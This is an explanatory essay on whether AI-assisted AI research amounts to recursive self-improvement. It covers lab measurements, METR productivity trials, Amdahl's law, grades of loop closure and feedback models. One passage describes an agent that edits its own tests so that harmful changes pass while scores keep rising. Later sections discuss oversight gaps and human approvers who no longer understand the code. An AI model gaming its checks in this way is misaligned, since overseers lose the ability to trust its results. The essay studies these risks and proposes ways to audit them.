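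The most dramatic number comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Because the task stayed the same, the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that Claude improved at this kind of work. But Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Engineers have already removed many inefficiencies from the code that trains frontier models, and AlphaEvolve's discovery shortened Gemini's training by only 1 percent.

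Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research project. It took real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent. With 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the improvement is probably real, though the evidence for it is not strong.

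This doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because they had made a poor choice at every one of these moments. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, at which the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64 percent of the comparisons when researchers go wrong and 20 percent when they do well, it would win half of them overall only if researchers went wrong about 68 percent of the time:

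0.68 × 64 + 0.32 × 20 ≈ 50

That would be a very high error rate for professional researchers. Most of their decisions probably fall between a detour and a strong move, and Anthropic reported no results for those.

### What OpenAI measured

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a coding model that it described as its first to be "instrumental in creating itself". *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports that researchers used early versions of the model to monitor and debug its own training run, track patterns during training and propose fixes. The model also built tools for comparing its behaviour with that of earlier models. Engineers used it to adapt its scaffold and find bugs that affected users, and during the launch it adjusted the number of chips to match demand. When one researcher wanted to know how much more work the model was doing per turn, the model wrote simple text-matching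 rules, ran them over the session logs and reported the results.

All of this is part of making and releasing a model, and some of it probably made the model better, though adjusting the number of chips during a launch doesn't make a model more capable. But people designed the training, and OpenAI credits the recent improvements to research projects that took months or years. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much the model sped up its own release or improved its own capabilities. "Instrumental" is a fair word for a good debugging assistant, but "creating itself" suggests far more than the examples show.

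In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives neither the starting share nor the final one, but the starting share can't have been more than 1 percent. Its agents' token use rose only about 22-fold over the same period, so the computing used for agents seems to have grown much faster than the amount of text they processed. OpenAI acknowledges that these adoption figures alone don't measure research progress.

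A fuller account followed in September. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 days for every eight-hour day that people worked, up from less than one before June. This measures running time, so failed work counts as much as successful work. Researchers also ran the most experiments per person since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) notes that the available computing power had also grown significantly, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

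Some of OpenAI's evidence is closer to a measure of saved effort. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. These are signs that agents removed a real delay by letting researchers fix broken experiments without waiting for a colleague.

The agents still needed a lot of direction. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI nevertheless considered that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that, according to Fortune (2026), could set its own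 research questions.

### What happened when METR timed developers

Engineers who say AI has quadrupled their output have to imagine how the same work would have gone without it, and people can be very bad at this. In a METR trial from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers believed AI had made them faster, and METR (2026) later noted that they had overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points on average. So if a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, a typical developer took 119 minutes with it and believed it had taken about 80.

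The trial showed that confident people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. It didn't show that AI tools are useless, though METR (2025) worried that readers would draw that conclusion. METR had recently found that AI could complete tasks that take people one or two hours. The trial covered a small group of people who knew their projects well, and it predates the agents Anthropic and OpenAI now rely on.

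METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval −38 to +9 percent), and the new ones took 4 percent less (−15 to +9 percent). Both intervals include zero. But METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks. One said he avoided submitting issues that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

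Leaving out such tasks can hide almost all of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes twenty hours without it and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the results will show no benefit.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to give up AI for the study, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to citing the second trial as proof of an 18 percent boost. He is right that the data can't support that number, but continuing to cite the 2025 slowdown as if it described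 current tools would be equally wrong.

### Speed and value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about the speed and the value of their work, which people often confuse. The median estimate was that their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, for example by asking how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

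The answers differ partly because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in one day that would otherwise have taken fifteen working days. Without AI, she would have made a simple chart in an afternoon that served her project nearly as well. She did the task fifteen times faster, but the value of her work hardly changed. The opposite can also happen, when AI makes possible an important project that nobody could have attempted before.

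Even the lower numbers may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, when the developers in that trial were working more slowly with AI than without it. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the results don't contradict each other, but the trial gives a reason to doubt respondents' memories of that period.

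Anthropic's fourfold figure is not directly comparable with METR's range of 1.4 to 2, because Anthropic asked about output, while METR's range refers to value. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff were thinking of the tasks they do now that they have AI, even though the question asked about projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic's researchers also had a stronger model than most of METR's respondents, so they may have gained more. METR suggests that AI companies check by asking managers or people who study productivity how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become.

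### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

Even a reliable measure of how much faster people code wouldn't show how much sooner the next model will be ready. Imagine a development cycle that takes 100 days, of which 30 go to writing code and 70 to everything else. If coding becomes eight times faster, it takes 3.75 days, and the whole cycle takes 73.75. The speedup is

1 / (0.7 + 0.3/8) = 1 / 0.7375 ≈ 1.36

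If coding took no time at all, the cycle would still take 70 days, a speedup of only 1.43 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic cites it in its essay. The 30 percent is an illustration, and the real share will differ between companies and projects, but whatever the share, each further improvement in coding saves less time. After the eightfold gain, making coding twice as fast again would save less than two days.

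The other steps can also get slower. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once its engineers produced more code. If review took 10 of the 70 remaining days and now takes twice as long because there is twice as much code to read, the cycle takes 83.75 days and the speedup falls from 1.36 to 1.19.

Much of the rest of the cycle is spent waiting for experiments. A training run that needs a thousand chips for two weeks will take two weeks however quickly someone wrote the code. If the chips are already in constant use, researchers who write experiments faster only make the queue longer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck. If it is a strong complement to AI capability, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, then better models will help less and less once chips run short. Coding agents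 also use chips, so when OpenAI raised the share of its research computing that goes to agents, it left a smaller share for experiments.

A company also has to choose which experiments to run. Suppose a team runs its ten most promising experiments, each with a 20 percent chance of success, and expects two discoveries. With AI it has time for ten more, but these test ideas it had rejected, and each has only a 10 percent chance. The team now runs twice as many experiments but expects only 50 percent more discoveries, three instead of two. Better judgement about which ideas to try would help more than faster coding. Anthropic reports this problem in its own work, where employees using AI come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

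### When AI speeds up the other steps

The 1.36 figure is for AI that helps only with coding. If AI also speeds up the rest of the work, the overall gain can be much larger, as this table shows for the same 100-day cycle.

| Coding speed | Speed of everything else | Length of cycle | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | unchanged | 73.75 days | 1.36 |
| instant | unchanged | 70 days | 1.43 |
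| 8 times | 1.25 times | 59.75 days | 1.67 |
| 8 times | 2 times | 38.75 days | 2.58 |
| 8 times | 4 times | 21.25 days | 4.71 |

Making everything other than coding 25 percent faster would raise the overall speedup more than making coding instant. The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on whether AI can ease the other limits, including the shortage of chips.

There are signs that faster coding can reduce the wait for experiments by freeing chips for research. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model in July 2026, rewrote the kernels that run OpenAI's models, the code that carries out the basic mathematical operations on the chips. Together with other kernel improvements, this cut the cost of serving the models by 20 percent. If a company uses half of its chips to serve customers and half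 for research, a 20 percent saving on the first half would free enough chips to expand its research computing by a fifth. But OpenAI says that demand is growing faster than its capacity, so the freed chips may go to customers instead.

Sol also worked on its own draft model, a smaller model that guesses the next few tokens. The main model then checks them all at once, which is faster than producing them one by one. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's architecture, started its training, and intervened when hardware failed or the training became unstable. This made text generation more than 15 percent more efficient. The case is unusually close to literal self-improvement, since Sol did much of the research and then ran more efficiently. But the main model still accepts or rejects each guess, so the change made Sol faster but not better at research.

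OpenAI writes that such gains "compound", and Brown told Anthropic's investors that the company's efficiency gains "stack", according to Willison's transcript. Both words can mean that the gains multiply, as a series of AlphaEvolve's savings would, even if no gain makes the next one easier to find. Cheaper agents can run more experiments, so earlier gains may have helped a little with later ones, but neither company has published a figure for how much.

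AI has also begun to help with open-ended research. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored the agents on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. Two people had closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computation, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Projects with such a clear score suit AI especially well because the agents can try many ideas and see at once which ones work.

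If AI keeps taking over the remaining steps, Amdahl's law will still apply, but the part of the work that limits the speedup will shrink. Favaro and Clark argue that this part is already small. In their view, most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, while great new ideas arrive years apart. They say that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, their evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because each person can direct far more work.

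If people still choose directions at the same speed, AI can make a company only so much faster. Suppose that choosing directions takes 5 percent of the original work and that AI does the other 95 percent instantly. The company then works 20 times faster, which would be an enormous change, but it can't go beyond that even if the next model is better at everything else. Progress would accelerate while the company approached that limit and then continue at the new, higher speed. For the acceleration to continue, AI would also have to speed up the choice of directions or improve the directions people choose.

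### Early recursion or tool use?

News reports of OpenAI's September account used both a strict and a loose definition of recursive self-improvement. Fortune's definition requires "little human intervention", which OpenAI says its agents can't yet manage. The definition in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* requires only that AI help develop AI that can contribute to further advances, which OpenAI's agents arguably do already.

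Some people see early recursion in these laboratories, as OpenAI did when it wrote of "early signs". They can point out that the models now contribute to nearly every step of AI research and that each generation contributes more than the last. A better Claude can suggest an experiment, run it and help interpret the result, whereas a better compiler doesn't help its programmers think of new optimisations. The share of the work that needs a person is also shrinking. On this view, the loop already exists even though people are still part of it.

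Others regard all this as people using very good tools. Turing Post concludes that Sol's work on kernels and its draft model was useful but doesn't show a system developing successive generations of AI entirely on its own. DeepLearning.AI's *RSI is the new AGI* describes RSI as a distant possibility that will probably require a number of breakthroughs. Among the sceptics it quotes, Arun Rao of UCLA expects RSI to take longer than Anthropic expects, and Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, points to shortages of data and computing power. Barnett's objection is more informative, because those shortages could limit progress even if AI did all the work.

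Critics also question the companies' motives. Anthropic published its essay a week after confidentially filing to go public, and *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported suspicions that the company wanted to stir up hype. Both Anthropic and OpenAI sell the coding agents whose benefits they describe. That is a good reason to want independent measurements, but it isn't evidence that the numbers are false. Anthropic itself published the main caveats about its figures, including the test in which Claude usually lost when compared with good decisions by the company's researchers.

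Yudkowsky's test of an outside push helps settle part of the dispute. If Anthropic suddenly received a much better coding model from outside, while its staff and chips stayed the same, its research would almost certainly go faster. Coding assistants are therefore part of a feedback loop, and people who call them mere tools understate this. But the evidence so far doesn't show that the loop can keep progress accelerating without more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated in September 2026 that it couldn't yet, although it was getting stronger. By that standard, what happened inside these companies up to the summer of 2026 was AI-assisted progress.

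## Must the loop run without humans?

People at AI companies still choose most of the research directions and approve much of the resulting work. If recursive self-improvement (RSI) has to run without humans, it hasn't begun, however fast AI is improving. But "without humans" can mean either that nobody reviews the improvements (a closed loop) or that people also don't choose the goal or supply the test of success.

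A company could close its loop and keep its whole staff. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described steps by which companies adopt AI. On the fourth, "the loop is fully closed" and hundreds or thousands of agents are running, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Cherny placed Anthropic on the third step, moving towards the fourth.

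### Three grades of closure

In their July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues graded loops by who or what determines whether a change is an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, as a programmer does when reading an assistant's code. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite or a reward model determines whether a change is an improvement, while people audit the results and choose what to release. A closed loop has no human review.

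Almost all the work falls into the middle grade. An automatic signal lets researchers run thousands of trials with little effort, but they still examine the results. The boundary with the third grade depends partly on what counts as the loop. AlphaGo Zero repeatedly updated its weights without anyone's approval, so its training run was a closed loop. DeepMind's researchers then examined the finished program and decided what to do next, which puts the project as a whole in the middle grade. The survey's finding is limited because a single person did the classifying. It may also have missed the most fully closed loops, since AI companies publish only some of what they do.

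The survey also sorted the work by what improves: a system's behaviour in use, its weights, its evaluator, or the research process itself. Chen and colleagues consider a closed loop that changes its own evaluator the most consequential combination. If an agent edits its own code and must pass a fixed set of tests, a harmful edit will usually fail. If the agent can also edit the tests, a harmful edit may pass because the tests have become easier, and every later edit will then only have to pass those easier tests. The scores would keep rising without anyone checking whether they still measured improvement.

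The survey treats control of the evaluator as decisive because every self-improvement loop relies on some signal to stand in for human judgement and can't improve further than that signal can guide it. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable signal, followed by tests that run the code, models trained to judge, and a model's confidence in its own answers. Systems with more reliable signals have generally improved more, though Chen and colleagues call this an observed pattern, not a measured law. The history of self-correction fits this pattern. Early systems had a model look for mistakes in its own reasoning without outside feedback, which often failed and sometimes made the answers worse. Nearly every newer system in the survey adds an outside check, which Chen and colleagues describe as "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability".

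Even a good evaluator can't detect that a system is working on the wrong problem. Chen and colleagues separate judging a proposed research direction from deciding which directions to consider or noticing that an old goal is no longer worth pursuing. Researchers can benchmark only the first. In one benchmark their survey describes, twelve frontier models rated the soundness of 1,099 research proposals and were consistently too optimistic. People in the middle grade can look at a rising score and decide that it measures the wrong thing, which a fixed evaluator can't do.

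*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an autonomous system that post-trained a 30-billion-weight model, handling the later stages of training that turn a raw model into a useful one. Over several weeks and four rounds, it chose the data and settings, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, with no human in the loop. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, the system's internal score kept reaching new records while its outside score stayed flat, so it began treating a very high internal score as evidence against a candidate. It could detect the problem only because an independent score existed. People were also still essential to the loop because they had set the objective and the range of changes the system could try.

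### Why require that no humans be needed?

Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks that using AI tools for AI research isn't enough to count as RSI. In TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI*, she says the companies are "just using AI for as much as they can", whereas the classic definition of RSI "is really that there are no humans needed". Favaro and Clark's definition is similar, requiring an AI to design and develop its successor fully autonomously. According to Cunningham, Clark has also called this "no-human-involved AI R&D". Richard Socher, whose start-up Recursive Superintelligence has RSI as its stated goal, wants the whole process of generating, implementing and validating research ideas to be automatic.

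Toner compares today's AI tools with earlier changes in programming. Programmers moved from machine code to assembly language and then to compiled languages. Each step took them further from the workings of the computer, but they were still "running the show". If coding agents are another such step, calling them RSI would hide the difference between a more powerful tool and a process that no longer needs its users. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers already take AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is on the way, and the strict definition at least keeps that evidence separate from the conclusion.

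Human involvement also matters for speed, because under Amdahl's law, any work that still has to pass through people limits how fast the whole process can go. A forum commenter, in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, points out that AI that chose experiments brilliantly could get around part of this limit by needing fewer of them. People also have power over research that can't continue without them, because they can halt it by stopping work.

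These are good reasons to care about full autonomy, but whether they justify including it in the definition depends on what "needed" means. Toner doesn't say that people have to be gone, and Favaro and Clark ask only what the AI is capable of. Both definitions could apply to a company that still employed all its researchers, so one would have to ask what would happen if the researchers left.

### Managing alone and being better off alone

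Ajeya Cotra of METR asked this question in April 2026 in *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She imagines removing all the people from a field of work and considers how far output would fall. In farming, it would always have fallen by 100 percent. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farmers much more productive, but they would sit idle without people to operate them. Removing the machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90 percent. The two losses can add up to more than 100 percent because people and machines each make the other more useful.

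Cotra then defines three thresholds. AI reaches adequacy when removing the people would no longer reduce output to zero. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already passed this last threshold, since a person who helps a chess program can only agree with its moves or make them worse.

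The invented figures below show how far apart these events could be. They give one laboratory's yearly progress, in arbitrary units, at five successive times.

| Stage | People and AI | AI alone | People alone | Effect of removing people | Effect of removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 40 | −100% | −60% |
| Adequacy | 150 | 3 | 40 | −98% | −73% |
| Parity | 300 | 60 | 40 | −80% | −87% |
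| Near-full automation | 1,000 | 800 | 40 | −20% | −96% |
| Supremacy | 2,000 | 2,100 | 40 | +5% | −98% |

In the second row, AI can manage without humans, but a company that removed them would lose 98 percent of its progress. AI does better without humans only in the last row. Someone who says that RSI requires "no humans" could mean the second row or the last. The fourth row meets Cotra's earlier definition, under which AI research is fully automated once the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25 percent. She admits that the 25 percent threshold is arbitrary.

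Adequacy would be hard to observe, because no company is likely to hand its research to AI that could barely do it. Cotra thought that if agents replaced everyone at an AI company, they would probably get catastrophically stuck within weeks. She wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still advance the field slightly over several years. Anthropic's staff gave some reason to expect trouble. In a small survey about Mythos Preview, five of 18 engineers thought it could soon replace a mid-level engineer, given a better scaffold. But its reported weaknesses included managing a vague week-long task, understanding the organisation's priorities, and checking its own work, all of which a team without people would have to do.

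For AI research, Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that. She expected supremacy within another year, because parity would in effect add millions of researchers. Her other three milestones apply the same thresholds to AI production, which covers chips, factories and power plants. AI research that needed no humans would still depend on huge numbers of them in those industries, so anyone who claims that a loop runs without people has to specify what the loop includes.

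Her definitions also pose a problem for the strict view of RSI. Until supremacy, removing people would by definition slow the research down. In the table, progress speeds up tenfold between the first row and the fourth, while people still contribute to the research. Anyone who is interested in RSI because it might make AI improve very quickly would miss that speedup by waiting until people are no longer involved. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raises a similar objection to one of Anthropic's risk assessments, arguing that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

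### Autonomous loops that stall and human loops that compound

A closed loop doesn't necessarily produce improvement. A self-hosting compiler can rebuild itself repeatedly without human help and never get better, and the self-play loops that Wang and colleagues ran all peaked and then declined. *A-Evolve-Training* also distinguishes between closing the loop and improving the output when it reports its own results. Its system also post-trained models of 120 and 550 billion weights from start to finish, but there was no public human result to compare them with, so this showed only that the loop could close at that scale, not whether the output was any good.

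An autonomous loop can produce good results without being recursive. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes an agent that post-trains small models and outperforms earlier agents of its kind on a fixed set of tests. One model it trained, with 1.7 billion weights, came close to the code generation score of the version released by the model's developer. But a model that small can't replace the agent that trained it, so the agent is no better in the next round.

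These examples lack what Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences calls operational closure. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, he defines it as the fraction of AI's potential help to research that survives checking and integration and reaches the next system. Despite its name, it has little to do with whether a loop is closed in Chen and colleagues' sense. Burtsev describes it as a property of the development process, not simply of the model's autonomy.

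A feedback loop that includes people can be stronger than one that runs without them. In Burtsev's model, the strength of the feedback depends partly on operational closure, the share of the agents' potential benefit that reaches the next model. Closure multiplies the feedback, so a low value can cancel the advantage of very capable agents. For example, one company's agents might work unsupervised and make discoveries that would make its research 40 percent more productive if all of them reached the next model. But most fail evaluation, can't run safely or never make it into the training run, so only a tenth of the benefit arrives and research becomes 4 percent more productive. A second company has weaker agents, whose discoveries could add 20 percent, but its engineers check the work carefully and build the good parts into the next model. Four-fifths of the benefit gets through, and research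 becomes 16 percent more productive.

Human involvement can also reduce operational closure. Burtsev notes that human review, like experimental capacity, may become a bottleneck as the volume of work grows. A team that can review 100 changes a week will let most of the benefit through when agents produce 120, but very little when they produce 10,000. At that volume, removing the reviewers would help if the automatic evaluator were good enough, but would do harm if it let mistakes into the next model.

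Progress can also compound with people in the loop. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed staff and a fixed number of chips, and each new model is as large an advance as the one before. If each model helps the staff finish the next one in a fifth less time, the intervals between models fall from 12 months to 9.6, then 7.7, then 6.1. Progress accelerates without extra people or computing power, even though people take part in every step. Whether any real laboratory behaves like this is an empirical question that can't be settled by counting the people involved.

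Prominent people in the industry already use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in a way that allows for human involvement. Bodkin and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applying it to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and saying it is "starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". His usage is hard to reconcile with that of Favaro and Clark at the same company, since people still supervise the work there. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, treated RSI as a matter of speed, saying that RSI as people describe it would be "a next level of acceleration". He thought the industry wasn't quite there yet.

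### Measuring how much of the research AI does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and of its effects. Several of these measures separate the two criteria.

The most direct way to measure the effect of removing people is to give the same research tasks to AI alone, to people alone and to mixed teams. The results would fill in the middle columns of the table above, at least for those tasks. Choosing the tasks would be difficult, because well-defined problems favour AI working alone and vague, lengthy ones favour mixed teams. The experiment would also need to specify how mixed teams divide the work. If a mixed team does better than AI alone, this shows that human review helps when the people only review the AI's work, but not when they work on separate parts of the task.

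To show how closed the loop is, companies could publish lists of what AI systems may do with and without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. But practice can differ from official permissions, and a person who approves everything is not much of a check, so Chan and colleagues also suggest software that tracks how researchers spend their time. A shift from designing experiments to reading AI output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would also show how much reviewing people do.

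Financial measures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. One is the share of research spending that goes to computing. If a company spends $6 billion of its $8 billion research budget on computing, the share is 75 percent. If it adds an $8 billion training run, the share rises to 87.5 percent, even though AI hasn't replaced anyone. The number of researchers can instead understate automation. People become more valuable when they do the few things that AI can't, so a company may keep hiring more of them until it no longer needs any.

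AI companies have begun to publish figures of this sort. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it. Anthropic has applied Epoch AI's automation scale to its own work. It reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development. Here "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. AI at least collaborates in more than 90 percent of the work.

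Percentages like these can give a poor idea of speed. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do nearly all of the research while one human activity, such as setting the overall direction, still limited the pace. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Automating the first 50 percent doubles the speed of research. At 98 percent automation, research is 50 times faster than with no automation, and at 99 percent it is 100 times faster. Going from 98 to 99 percent therefore also doubles the speed, but it would barely show up in the statistics. Many of the fourteen measures also lag, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because they record automation that has already happened.

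### What the absence of people would change

One reason it matters whether people stay in the loop is speed. If each new model requires a month of human decisions that nothing can shorten, models can't arrive more often than once a month. If AI took over those decisions, that limit would disappear, although others would remain, such as the time a training run takes.

Burtsev's model separates this effect from recursion itself. An improvement takes effect only when it reaches the next system, so gains can compound at most once per development cycle, however much research happens in between. If each gain leads to another one and a half times as large, gains can grow 2.25-fold in a year with a six-month cycle and about fivefold with a three-month cycle. Removing humans might shorten the cycle, but in his model, whether gains grow or shrink depends on how strong the feedback is and how quickly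 research gets harder, not on the cycle's length. If each gain leads to a smaller one, a shorter cycle makes the gains die out sooner.

Oversight is also at stake, which Chan and colleagues define as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. Their "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap, because agents produce more work than people can read, and researchers who stop writing code may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and can be monitored without concern for their privacy, and researchers who spend less time on routine work could spend more time checking.

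Human oversight of individual changes requires people in the loop, but their presence doesn't guarantee that it works. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and that his colleagues increasingly depended on models to understand what was going on. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human reviewers made fewer comments per line. They argue that approving work one doesn't understand is meaningless. A loop with such an approver still counts as having a human in it, but it may effectively run without one.

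Bodkin and colleagues think existing measures don't capture whether people understand the research. The closest is how often people step in to correct an agent, but someone can send work back because a test failed without having read the code. They propose that independent auditors choose important pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. At least one person would have to understand each key part, but nobody would have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field already knows. If the team failed, work on that piece would stop until they could explain it.

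## How strong must the feedback be for gains to compound?

The gains from a development loop can fail to compound with or without people in the loop. AI research gets harder as researchers use up the easier discoveries, so gains compound only if each one helps research more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next discovery. Economists express this as a number that must exceed one. A rough estimate from September 2026 is a little over 0.5, but changing a single input is enough to raise it above one.

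### When ideas get harder to find

Cunningham and colleagues build their model from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. If a bakery that hires 1 percent more bakers makes 0.6 percent more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.6. If the elasticity stays constant, doubling the number of bakers multiplies the bread by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

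Their starting point is a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, in which people do all the research. A fixed team improves algorithmic efficiency, A, at a speed that depends on A's current level. Past discoveries can speed up the team by giving it better ideas to build on, or slow it down by using up the best ideas. Suppose the elasticity of the team's speed with respect to A is 0.4, so that when A doubles, the team adds efficiency 1.32 times as fast as before (2^0.4). Because A is now twice as large, its percentage growth rate has fallen by 34 percent. The growth rate would hold steady if the elasticity were one, and would rise if the elasticity were higher.

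In industries from farming to semiconductors, this elasticity is well below one, and growth has stayed steady only because companies kept adding researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms also put it below one when they leave out any help from AI.

### Adding AI to the search

The next step is to let AI do some of the research. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computation, and a more capable model helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its two elasticities, and it adds to the effect of past discoveries:

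total strength = (effect of past discoveries on discovery) + (effect of capability on discovery) × (effect of efficiency on capability)

If the total exceeds one, progress accelerates even though the company adds no people or chips.

For example, suppose that the first effect is 0.4, that 1 percent more efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, and that 1 percent more capability speeds up discovery by 0.2 percent. The total is 0.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate falls by 13 percent, instead of the 34 percent it would fall with the first effect alone. AI helps this company a lot, but progress still slows unless it gets continuing outside help. If 1 percent more capability sped up discovery by 0.35 percent, the total would be 1.1, and the growth rate would rise by 7 percent with each doubling.

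### Why full automation isn't enough

I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the modern version of his argument, in which AI systems expand the effective research workforce and that workforce builds better systems, which expand it further. Both of these claims can be true even if progress is slowing down.

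A fully automated laboratory might run 1,000 AI researchers on a fixed number of chips. If they double the efficiency of AI in a year, the same chips can then run 2,000. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, the next will take 18 months and the one after that 27 months. If each takes only one and a half times as much, the next will take nine months and the one after that less than seven. With the same chips and the same degree of automation, the two cases differ only in how quickly research gets harder, a factor missing from Good's premises.

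The best defence of Good's conclusion is empirical. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. If so, each doubling of research effort has produced more than one doubling of efficiency, and progress in the automated laboratory would accelerate. But another Forethought paper, *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, gives only about a 50 percent chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself.

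### Putting numbers into the condition

To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three terms:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

This product crosses one exactly when the total strength does, but the two numbers otherwise differ. In the example above, the total is 0.8 and the product is 0.4 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67.

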